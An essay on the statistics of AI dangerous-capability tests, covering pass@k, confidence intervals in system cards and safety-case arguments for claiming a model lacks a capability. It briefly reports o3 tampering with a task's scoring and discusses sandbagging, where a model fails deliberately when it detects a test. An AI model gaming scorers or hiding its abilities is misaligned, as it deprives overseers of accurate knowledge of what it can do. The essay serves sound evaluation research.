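AI developers publish the results of dangerous-capability tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Some cards conclude that a model lacks a capability. In 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded that neither GPT-5.5 nor the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. To put an interval around a test result, a reader needs the number of tasks, the number of attempts per task, the value of k, the estimator, and what the evaluator resampled. Published results usually omit at least one of these.

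Many developers did not report how many attempts their evaluations used in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares seven developers in a table, and only two of its entries on tools and repeated attempts include a value of k. One lists pass@5 for long-form virology questions. The other lists pass@12 for hacking challenges, mostly pass@1 for self-improvement, and consensus@32 (the most common of 32 answers) for multiple-choice biology. Three of the remaining entries read "No tests reported".

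The next table covers eight evaluations in cyber, biology and AI research. Seven come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. The other comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent must attack from start to finish.

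| Evaluation and model | Published by | Tasks | Attempts per task | k | Estimator | Interval given with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF challenges, GPT-5 | OpenAI | over 100 | 16 | 12 | not stated | not stated for pass@12 |
| Cyber range, GPT-5 | OpenAI | 5 | 30 | 12 | not stated | not stated for pass@12 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5 | OpenAI, for SecureBio | not stated | 10 | 1 | mean score | standard deviation across ten full runs |
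| Cyber range, GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 15 | 16 | 16 | pass if any attempt succeeds | not stated |
| Expert cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, for AISI | not stated | not stated | 1 and 5 | not stated | a ± figure of unstated kind |
| "The Last Ones" range, Claude Mythos Preview | AI Security Institute | 1 | 10 | 1 | count of completed runs | lowest and highest run, for steps completed |
| ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 41 | 5 | 5 | partial credit pooled over attempts | not stated |
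| ReproBAIT (rebuilding biological AI models from papers), GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, for SecureBio | 6 | not stated | not stated | share of published performance | not stated |

### OpenAI's bootstrap note

Of OpenAI's 2025 system cards, the *o3-mini System Card* (January) explains the intervals most fully: "By default, we treat the dataset as fixed and only resample attempts." This is the attempt bootstrap, so the intervals are for performance on the fixed suite. OpenAI warned that the method can underestimate uncertainty on very small datasets because it leaves out variation between problems. It added that the intervals can be too tight when a problem's success rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts.

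The cards for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) contain both warnings but omit the sentence about the fixed dataset. They describe the method as resampling attempts "per problem", which means the same thing. The matching passage in the GPT-5.5 card keeps OpenAI's general warning that its tests give only a lower bound on capability, but omits the explanation of the bootstrap.

Both warnings are correct, but the first is too narrow. The attempt-only variance and the full variance both shrink in proportion to 1/N, so the attempt bootstrap misses the same share of the error with 500 tasks as with five. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, its intervals failed for the population of tasks even when the suite had 99 tasks.

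The note also covers only pass@1, while OpenAI's main measure for both CTF challenges and the cyber range was pass@12. The same bootstrap would be centred too low for pass@12. For a scenario with one success in 30 attempts, it would be centred at 0.33 instead of 0.40 (own calculation).

### What the scores count

A pass@k score can be ambiguous even when k is stated. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each CTF challenge and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", without defining the best set. If one of the 16 attempts succeeded, the combinatorial estimate of pass@12 would be 0.75. If the best set means the 12 most successful attempts, the challenge would score 1, and the reported figure would be pass@16 (own calculation).

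OpenAI also changed how it scores the cyber range. In the GPT-5 version, one success in 30 attempts scores 0.40 with the combinatorial estimator. In the GPT-5.5 version, one success in 16 attempts counts as a full pass, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Using exactly k attempts also makes the newer score noisy. A model would pass a scenario with p = 0.04 in about 48% of repeated evaluations (own calculation). GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario called Firewall Evasion, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed it again. The three models passed 12, 11 and 14 of the 15 scenarios, respectively, and the difference between 12 and 11 could easily be due to chance.

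OpenAI mislabelled one set of results as pass@10. It tested several agents on three biology-related computer tasks, such as ordering DNA online, and reported "a success rate over 10 rollouts (pass@10)", but a success rate estimates pass@1. An agent with a 10% success rate has a pass@10 of 65%, so readers who trust the label could greatly underestimate an agent's capability. The scores also include 17%, 83% and 92%, which are impossible with ten attempts but match 2, 10 and 11 successes in 12 (own calculation).

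ExploitBench awards partial credit on 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each one, a grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the vulnerable code to running arbitrary code. OpenAI counted every sign that appeared in any of five attempts, and gave full credit if any attempt ran arbitrary code. The combined score can exceed that of the best single attempt. If one attempt shows four signs, another shows four different ones, and the other three add none, the task scores 50%, although the best single attempt scores only 25%.

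GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. If the vulnerabilities were a random sample and Astra earned full credit on each with a complete exploit, the one-sided 95% lower limit on pass@5 for the population they were drawn from would be 93% (own calculation). OpenAI cautions that the score may be inflated because the model may have learned about old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead.

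For CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, OpenAI ran three attempts at each of 34 tasks and reported pass@1. It wanted to measure consistency, partly because defenders may notice an attacker who makes many attempts. If an attacker can try only once before being caught, pass@1 is a better measure of danger than pass@k with a larger k, however much computing power the attacker has.

A model's success rate can be much higher over several attempts than on one. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks from the security company Irregular, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 26%. GPT-5.4 solved 5, with an average success rate of 9%. OpenAI's summary does not include the number of attempts, so readers can't tell which k applies to the counts of solved challenges.

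### Plus-or-minus figures in biology

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, ran GPT-5 and other models ten times on several question sets. In its results, which OpenAI published, the figure after the ± sign is the standard deviation of the ten scores. It measures how much scores vary between runs and is not a confidence interval.

On a test about human pathogens, GPT-5 scored 53.7 ± 3.2% and the earlier model o3 scored 58.3 ± 2.1%, where ± is the standard deviation across ten runs. The standard error of each average is smaller than this by a factor of √10. The averages are therefore 3.8 standard errors apart, so o3 almost certainly did better on these questions (own calculation), even though the reported ranges overlap. These figures reflect only variation between runs, so they don't show whether o3 would also do better on new questions.

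For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write up 52 laboratory protocols, with three questions on each about what had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on the 156 questions, above a threshold of 36.4% set from the performance of human experts. A margin that covers new protocols depends on how closely related the three questions on each protocol are. If they are independent, the 95% margin is at most about 8 points, and the whole interval is above the threshold. If the model always gets all three right or all three wrong, the margin could be as large as 14 points and the interval would include the threshold (own calculation). The threshold is also uncertain, because it comes from only 12 experts.

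In one of OpenAI's biology tests, each problem gave the model five candidate proteins, one of which bound to a target, and asked which ones would bind. Astra scored 0.0%, against a threshold of 30%. Naming one candidate at random would have scored 20%. The model wasn't told how many candidates were correct, which made the task harder, but a score so far below guessing is still hard to attribute to ignorance alone. The test had hundreds of problems, so an upper limit on the success rate would be very low, but it would apply only to that prompt and format. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a variable name that each problem had a single correct answer.

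### Intervals that allow for the choice of tasks

On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, OpenAI reports a pass@5 of 90.5% ± 12.9% for GPT-5.5 and 71.4% ± 19.8% for GPT-5.4. The card gives neither the number of tasks nor the kind of interval, but both can be inferred fairly clearly from the figures. If GPT-5.5 solved 19 of 21 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 15, a normal approximation with tasks as the unit gives these margins (own calculation). The intervals therefore appear to be for pass@5 over the wider population of tasks, not just the tasks tested.

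The pass@1 results fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% ± 15.9%. In the AI Security Institute's charts for similar tasks, each score averages five runs. If GPT-5.5 also made five attempts at each of 21 tasks, treating all 105 attempts as independent would have given a margin of 9 points, and counting only the variation between attempts at the same task would have given about 6 (own calculation). Readers could therefore see ±6 or ±16 points for the same data, depending on how the margin was calculated, which the system card does not explain.

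The normal approximation gives GPT-5.5 an interval of 90.5% ± 12.9%, which extends above 100%, as it often does for scores near 100%. Exact 95% intervals would be 70% to 99% for GPT-5.5 and 48% to 89% for GPT-5.4 (own calculation). These overlap between 70% and 89%, although the models' scores differ by 19 points.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also accounts for the choice of tasks in the uncertainty of its time-horizon estimates. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes with a given probability. Unlike pass@k, which describes how success rises with more attempts, it describes how success on one attempt falls as tasks get longer. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI computed the uncertainty bands from 1,000 resamples of tasks and then of runs, as in a two-stage bootstrap.

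METR, a research nonprofit that popularised the measure, resamples families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. AISI uses a success probability of 80% for its main estimates, while METR's best-known figures use 50%. METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours, so the upper end was more than six times the lower end.

That interval is wide mainly because METR had too few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. AISI had the same problem, with only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so its results gave little indication of how long a task must be before the model starts to fail. Adding longer tasks would help with this, but more attempts at the same tasks wouldn't.

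METR also has to decide what counts as a success. According to OpenAI's summary, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of a METR task that involved speeding up a program. METR scores such runs as zero. This is sensible for measuring ability at the intended task, but the ability to cheat a scorer may itself be dangerous.

### A network attack that succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to complete it at all. In May, AI Security Institute reported that a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model, had completed it in 6 of 10. The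 numbers below are own calculations, with exact two-sided intervals:

| Completed attempts | 95% interval for p | Estimated pass@3 | 95% interval for pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 0.71 | 19% to 96% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 0.97 | 60% to 99.8% |

One completed attack shows that the capability exists, without any need for an interval, provided that the model didn't exploit a flaw in the simulation. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With the earlier version, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts could plausibly be as low as 19% or as high as 96%.

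These results also leave the improvement between versions uncertain. If both versions had the same p, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 to 6 about 37% of the time (own calculation). AISI had further evidence that the newer version was stronger, because that version completed another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

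Success counts from ten attempts can be unstable, as reports on GPT-5.5 show. OpenAI reported that the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave the AI Security Institute's result as 2 of 10, and the institute reported 3 of 10 in May. The tests may have used different checkpoints, but chance alone could account for the differences. A system with a 0.2 probability of success per attempt succeeds one, two or three times in ten attempts about 77% of the time. One, two and three successes give pass@3 estimates of 0.30, 0.53 and 0.71 (own calculation).

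AISI's charts of average steps completed have a shaded band around each line, from the lowest run to the highest. This band isn't a confidence interval, because it tends to widen as the evaluator adds runs, whereas a confidence interval for the average tends to narrow. Some of the lines average ten runs and others five at the largest budgets, so the bands aren't directly comparable. The averages are still informative because they count partial progress. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

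All ten attempts were on one network, so they don't measure the success rate on others. Even if AISI had drawn this network at random from a wider population, one solved network out of one would give a 95% interval of 2.5% to 100% for the share that the model could solve within ten attempts (own calculation). AISI designed the network itself and describes several ways in which real targets are harder. The simulation has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alert. The attacker also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

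In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Anyone who took the failure as evidence of inability would have had to reverse that conclusion a month later.

AISI also expects success rates to rise with longer attempts. It limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money can therefore increase p as well as k.

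### Five scenarios without a success

The cyber range in the GPT-5 card is a good case for recalculating the limits, because the main model, gpt-5-thinking, never succeeded without help. OpenAI tested it on five scenarios with 30 attempts at each, and all 150 attempts failed. The formulas for records without a success give these one-sided 95% upper limits on pass@12 (own calculation):

| Target | Upper limit on pass@12 |
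|---|---|
| Any one of the five scenarios | 69.8% |
| Average over the five scenarios | 21.3% |
| Average over the population of similar scenarios | 45.1% |

The 45.1% figure depends on the assumption that OpenAI's five scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter, but OpenAI wrote them to test particular skills. If an attacker makes 100 attempts, the limit rises to 86% for both the suite average and the population average.

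These limits also apply only when the model works without help. gpt-5-thinking occasionally solved two of the five scenarios when OpenAI gave it a rough plan of the attack. An attacker with some expertise could supply such a plan.

OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models did not meet its threshold for high cyber risk. The range results alone couldn't support that conclusion if the threshold concerns attacks in general, because a model that solves almost half of similar scenarios within 12 attempts could have produced the same results. OpenAI had other evidence, including the CTF results and an assessment by the security company Pattern Labs.

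Pattern Labs' assessment has a similar weakness. In it, gpt-5-thinking solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded from the failures on the hard challenges that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Four failures out of four give an upper limit of 53% on the share of similar hard challenges that the model could solve with the same number of attempts (own calculation). In its summary, OpenAI says that Pattern Labs ran each challenge several times but doesn't give the number, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the model's success rate for those four particular challenges.

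A smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did better on the range than the main model. It solved Simple Privilege Escalation, in which the agent has to gain higher access rights on a small network, in 2 of 30 attempts. Its estimated pass@12 is 0.65 on that scenario and 0.13 on average over the five. With one of five scenarios solved, the upper limit for the population rises to 66% (own calculation). OpenAI still judged that the result did not amount to significant cyber risk, because the scenario requires little planning or depth of skill. That reason concerns the difficulty of the task, so an interval for the success rate cannot confirm or refute it.

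An earlier system, ChatGPT agent, failed all 16 attempts at the same scenario when OpenAI first tested it. When OpenAI tested it again for the GPT-5 card, one of 30 attempts succeeded, which OpenAI attributed to the larger number of trials. If the true p is 1 in 30, 16 attempts will all fail 58% of the time. The estimated pass@12 rose from 0 to 0.40, which is still below the exact upper limit of 0.89 calculated from the first 16 failures (own calculation).

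If no scenario is solved, the upper limit for the population falls as the range gains scenarios. In April 2025, OpenAI had only two scenarios, and neither o3 nor o4-mini solved either without help, so the limit was 78%. It is 45% with five unsolved scenarios and would be 18% with 15 (own calculation). OpenAI had expanded the range to 15 scenarios by April 2026, but by then GPT-5.5 could solve 14 of them, including all five that gpt-5-thinking had failed.

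## Safety-case arguments: from a bound on test tasks to a claim of inability

A model's failures on a cyber range, such as gpt-5-thinking's 150, don't by themselves show that it can't carry out real attacks. To conclude that, a developer also needs an argument connecting the test tasks to those attacks.

### The steps of the argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer has to show that the model would pose no unacceptable risk even without safeguards:

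1. The developer lists possible harms, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically literate person with little security knowledge uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the easiest harms, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
2. Two sets of capture-the-flag challenges stand in for finding weaknesses and exploiting them. The threshold is the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of experience.
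3. The model scores no higher than the threshold, and the evaluators show that they tried hard enough to get its best performance.
4. The developer concludes that the model can't raise the attacker to the apprentice's level.

Pass@k can serve as the score in step 3. The template doesn't specify k, the number of tasks or the number of attempts, but the choice of k can change the result. Suppose the apprentice solves 30% of the challenges and the model's pass@1 is 10%. If the model has a 10% chance of solving each challenge on every attempt, its pass@10 is 65%, well above the 30% threshold. If it always solves a tenth of the challenges and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 10% (own calculation).

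The template also doesn't account for chance in the results, which isn't among the eight ways Goemans and colleagues say the argument could fail. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied how much confidence the template's conclusions deserve. They point out that the claim in step 3 can have probability 1, because it only describes the score during the evaluation. But step 4 is about what the model can do, so the developer needs an upper limit on pass@k as well as the recorded score.

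Step 4 also covers attacks outside the suite, so it needs either a bound for the task population or a reason to believe that real attacks are no easier than the test tasks. Goemans and colleagues take the second approach, using experts and experiments with human participants to show that the challenges are adequate.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) outlines the same argument, using tasks that the company's researchers believe are "closely correlated" with the capabilities needed for severe harm. Correlation alone is too weak to show inability, because scores on two sets of tasks can rise together from one model to the next even if one set is much harder. If the test tasks are the harder set, a model could fail all of them and still succeed at the real ones.

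The argument fails if any of its steps fails. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a fragment with seven independent components requires 99.3% confidence in each. A confidence limit isn't the probability that a claim is true, so a developer can't use it directly in that calculation, but she can set the test's confidence level at 99.3%. Ruling out a population average above 5% requires 59 tasks without a success at the 95% level and 97 at the 99.3% level (own calculation).

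### Easier tasks in place of a random sample

Experts choose dangerous-capability tasks by hand, and Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead them to choose tasks the model does badly on.

Hand-picking can also make failure more informative if the evaluator picks tasks that are easier than real attacks. Suppose that for every attack she is worried about, her suite contains a task at least as easy for the model. The model's pass@k on any of those attacks is then no higher than its pass@k on the easiest test task. If every attempt fails, the single-task limit of 1 − 0.05^(k/n) therefore applies to each of those attacks (own calculation).

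This limit needs no random sampling, and it applies to each attack rather than to the average. Unlike the population limit, it keeps falling as the evaluator makes more attempts per task. For k = 10, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts per task lowers it from 25.9% to 3.0%. Barrett and colleagues encourage this kind of selection in their checklist for developers, which includes replacing a particularly difficult test task with an easier one.

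It is hard to show that a task is easier for the model, because experts tend to judge by what people find easy. An incidental obstacle, like the office network that stopped Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's industrial range, can make a supposedly easy task hard, and a human attacker might remove it by hand.

Easy tasks also stop being useful once a model can solve them. In Pattern Labs' assessment of gpt-5-thinking, only the four hard challenges could still support a claim of inability, and fewer real attacks are harder than those four. Nobody can write a test task in advance for an entirely new kind of attack, so Goemans and colleagues propose watching for such attacks after release.

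Even a large number of failures on a test proves nothing about real use unless the two are linked. Kaur (2026) shows this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* with a general construction, which the following numbers illustrate. Suppose a model produces harmful output for only one kind of request. That kind makes up 0.01% of the requests an evaluator samples from and 99% of those that attackers send. A test with 520 requests will find no harm 95% of the time, although attackers nearly always succeed (own calculation).

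Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object more broadly to safety cases that rest on tests of a finished model. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of the decisions they made while designing it, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They argue that AI developers' safety cases should also cover decisions made during training, such as measures to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

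A reason to expect the model to fail on untested tasks would strengthen an inability argument. A developer who removed the relevant biology papers from the training data has such a reason, though an attacker might supply the papers.

### Settings that hide a capability

An upper bound on p applies only to the prompt, tools and sampling temperature used in the test. With Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for pass@100 was higher than for pass@1. At a low temperature the attempts resemble each other, so if one fails, the others probably will too. A higher temperature produces more varied attempts, and only one of them has to succeed for the task to count as solved under pass@k.

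*Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) varied the prompt as well as the temperature. The prompt and temperature that gave Codex its best pass@1 on HumanEval scored 16.1 points below the default settings at k = 10 and 42.7 points below at k = 100.

An evaluator should therefore tune for the k that matters, but she can't do this on tasks the system never solves, because every setting scores zero. She needs easier practice tasks from the same field. Goemans and colleagues recommend repeatedly improving the prompts, tools and training on a separate development set until further work brings little gain.

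A model may also fail on purpose when it detects a test (sandbagging). If it does so on every attempt, it produces only failures however large n is, and the upper limit describes the model's behaviour under test instead of its ability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, but a developer would need new evidence to say the same of a 2026 model.

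One proposal is to train the model on examples of successful attempts, which should bring out a hidden ability. The training can fail if the examples show a method that the model can't learn, even though it could succeed in another way.

Kaur recommends a positive control: running the same test on a model known to have the capability. Suppose the test detects the capability in such a model half the time and never gives a false positive. A negative result then only halves the odds that a new model is capable. With a 90% detection rate, a negative result cuts the odds by a factor of ten (own calculation). Kaur writes that almost no laboratories report this rate.

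A positive control can expose broken tools and poor prompts, but it doesn't rule out sandbagging. Kaur notes that the detection rate will be too high if the model under test behaves differently when it recognizes signs of an evaluation.

### Retries that depend on each other

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k describes an attacker who makes k independent attempts, each with the same chance of success, but real attackers can change their approach.

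Suppose one prompt in 20 lets a model solve a task half the time, and the other prompts never work. An evaluator who picks one prompt at random and uses it for all 100 attempts has a 95% chance of seeing only failures. The resulting 3.0% upper limit on p is correct for a prompt that doesn't work. An attacker who writes a new prompt for each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success each time, and a 92% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (own calculation). The evaluator could avoid this mistake by spreading her attempts over many prompts.

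An attacker can also learn from failures. If the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure adds 0.1 percentage points to the next attempt's chance, the attacker succeeds within 50 attempts 73% of the time, compared with 5% for 50 independent attempts at 0.1% (own calculation). An evaluator who assumed independence would greatly underestimate the danger, even after measuring the first attempt's chance correctly.

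The limits that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derived for staged tasks allow attackers to adapt, provided that the chance of passing the next stage is never higher than the chance in the test. This must hold after every possible history of earlier attempts, including any notes and changes to the tools, not just on average. Their method assumes this condition and doesn't test it.

One solution is to test whole campaigns. Kaur counts an expert's 100 attempts, each informed by the last, as one trial instead of 100. Another trial requires starting over with a different operator or random seed. Ten failed campaigns then give an upper limit of 26% on the chance that a campaign succeeds, and lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 failed campaigns (own calculation). Running that many is expensive with human experts but may be affordable with an AI agent that keeps notes between attempts.

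### When an attacker can recognise a success

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving". A 20-sided die rolls a given number only 5% of the time, but its "pass@100" is 99.4%. Brooker argues that people who use AI agents aren't satisfied with one success in ten tries and often need every step of a task to work. He accepts pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no human involved.

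Brooker's objection is right for most products, but some attackers meet his conditions for an exception. Someone breaking into a server, for example, can check automatically whether an attempt worked and doesn't care about the failures. Brooker also complains that some value of k makes any system look good. Someone making an inability claim may be tempted to do the opposite and choose a small k, which makes a dangerous system look harmless.

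Where the check is unreliable, retries help less. Let h be the probability that a failed attempt ends the campaign, because the attacker mistakes it for a success and acts on it, or because someone catches him. To succeed on attempt i, he must get through i − 1 failures without the campaign ending, and then succeed. Adding up these probabilities over k attempts gives

chance of success = p × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p) × (1 − h)

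With h = 0 this is pass@k. For the string-decoding problem's p of 0.005, it gives (own calculation):

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 26.0% | 33.4% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

If one failure in ten ends the campaign, an attacker with 1,000 attempts is no more likely to succeed than one who has about ten attempts and can check perfectly whether each worked.

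Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured a similar effect on HumanEval. They generated 200 programs per problem, accepted the first that passed the original tests, and then checked it with more thorough tests. A correct program earned one point, and a faulty program that had passed the original tests lost between zero and eight points. When the penalty for faulty programs was above zero, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero, even though making more attempts carried no penalty.

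The same applies to attackers only if acting on a false success wastes substantial time or resources. Someone testing stolen passwords loses little from a wrong one, but someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks and scarce materials. In the laboratory case, pass@k at large k would overstate the danger.

False successes also affect evaluators. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts and AI judges rechecked mathematics solutions that had passed an automatic check. The more attempts a model had needed before one passed, the more likely the solution was to be wrong. On very hard tasks, correct solutions are rare, but wrong ones can continue to pass the check.

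If a scorer wrongly passes 0.1% of failures, a system that can't do a task at all will have an apparent pass@1000 of 63%. Over a suite of 2,000 attempts, such a system has an 86% chance of at least one false success (own calculation). Someone therefore has to inspect any rare success before counting it.

### Working back from an attacker's budget

k can be set to the attacker's budget divided by the cost of an attempt plus whatever a failure costs him. Goemans and colleagues allow up to $1,000 for an attacker who could be anyone from a complete novice to a professional with up to ten years' experience, and $1–10 million per operation for a moderately resourced state. At $2 per attempt, an attacker with $1,000 can make 500 attempts. If each failure also costs him $18 for a new account and server, he can make 50. If one failure in ten gets him caught, k is effectively about ten, however large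 his budget.

The evaluator then chooses the highest average pass@k that she would accept, L. If she can treat her tasks as a random sample and expects no successes, she needs

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − L), rounded up, with n = k

More attempts than k per task don't lower the population limit. With fewer than k, she needs extra tasks to make up the same total number of attempts, so she saves nothing. For k = 500, with $2,000 to write each task and $2 per attempt, the plans are (own calculation):

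| Upper limit on average pass@500 | Tasks | Total attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2,500 | $15,000 |
| 20% | 14 | 7,000 | $42,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 14,500 | $87,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 29,500 | $177,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 149,500 | $897,000 |

An evaluator who relies on easier tasks instead of random sampling needs about 29,200 attempts at each task to get a 5% limit. For three tasks, this costs about $181,000, nearly the same as the 59-task suite, so the choice depends on whether she can more easily defend her sampling or her judgement of difficulty.

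Neither plan works when the attacker is a state. A state with a budget of $1 million could buy 500,000 attempts at a task, so the 59-task plan would cost about $59 million. Claims about such attackers have to rest mainly on evidence other than counts of failures.

These plans also assume that every attempt will fail, which may not happen even if the claim is true. If the population's average pass@500 is really 2%, a suite of 59 tasks has only a 30% chance of producing no success. The evaluator can decide in advance to accept a few solved tasks, but she then needs a larger suite to support the same 5% limit (own calculation):

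| Solved tasks allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of meeting the limit if the true average is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |

Before the test, the evaluator has to fix how many successes she will allow. If she adds tasks whenever the model solves one, she gives herself several chances to make the claim, and the confidence limit no longer has 95% coverage.

Kaur bases the standard of evidence on how bad each wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The test must then shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If a dangerous model solves 5% of tasks and a safe one solves 2.5%, this takes 178 tasks without a success, about three times as many as it takes to put a 95% upper confidence limit of 5% on the success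 rate (own calculation). A suite large enough to rule out a high success rate may therefore still be too small to justify a release.

### One success against many failures

Strict inability means that the model can't do the task under any prompt, with any tools or in any number of attempts. Testing can disprove it with one verified success but can't prove it, because any finite number of failures is compatible with a small enough positive p. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise warns that the worst behaviour found in testing is typically only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do.

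Kaur argues that a record with no safety failures can sometimes be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. In an example that compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 trials, seeing no harmful outputs shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 14, while seeing one shifts them by a factor of seven, also towards the lower rate.

Both results favour the safer rate, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials. The comparison between them concerns how often harm occurs, so it doesn't support a claim that harm can't occur.

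Developers can make the weaker claim that the model rarely succeeds, which an occasional success does not disprove. Whether a low success rate is reassuring then depends on k and on the task.

In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber risk, so a safety case for that model can no longer rely on a general claim of cyber inability. Goemans and colleagues describe two alternative arguments for a capable model, either that safeguards prevent the harm or that the model will behave well even though it could cause harm.

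Inability claims now concern narrower capabilities, such as AI self-improvement in OpenAI's 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models. For that capability, the relevant k may be very large, because the developer itself could be making the attempts. It can run thousands of agents at once and can often check automatically whether a change improved a model.
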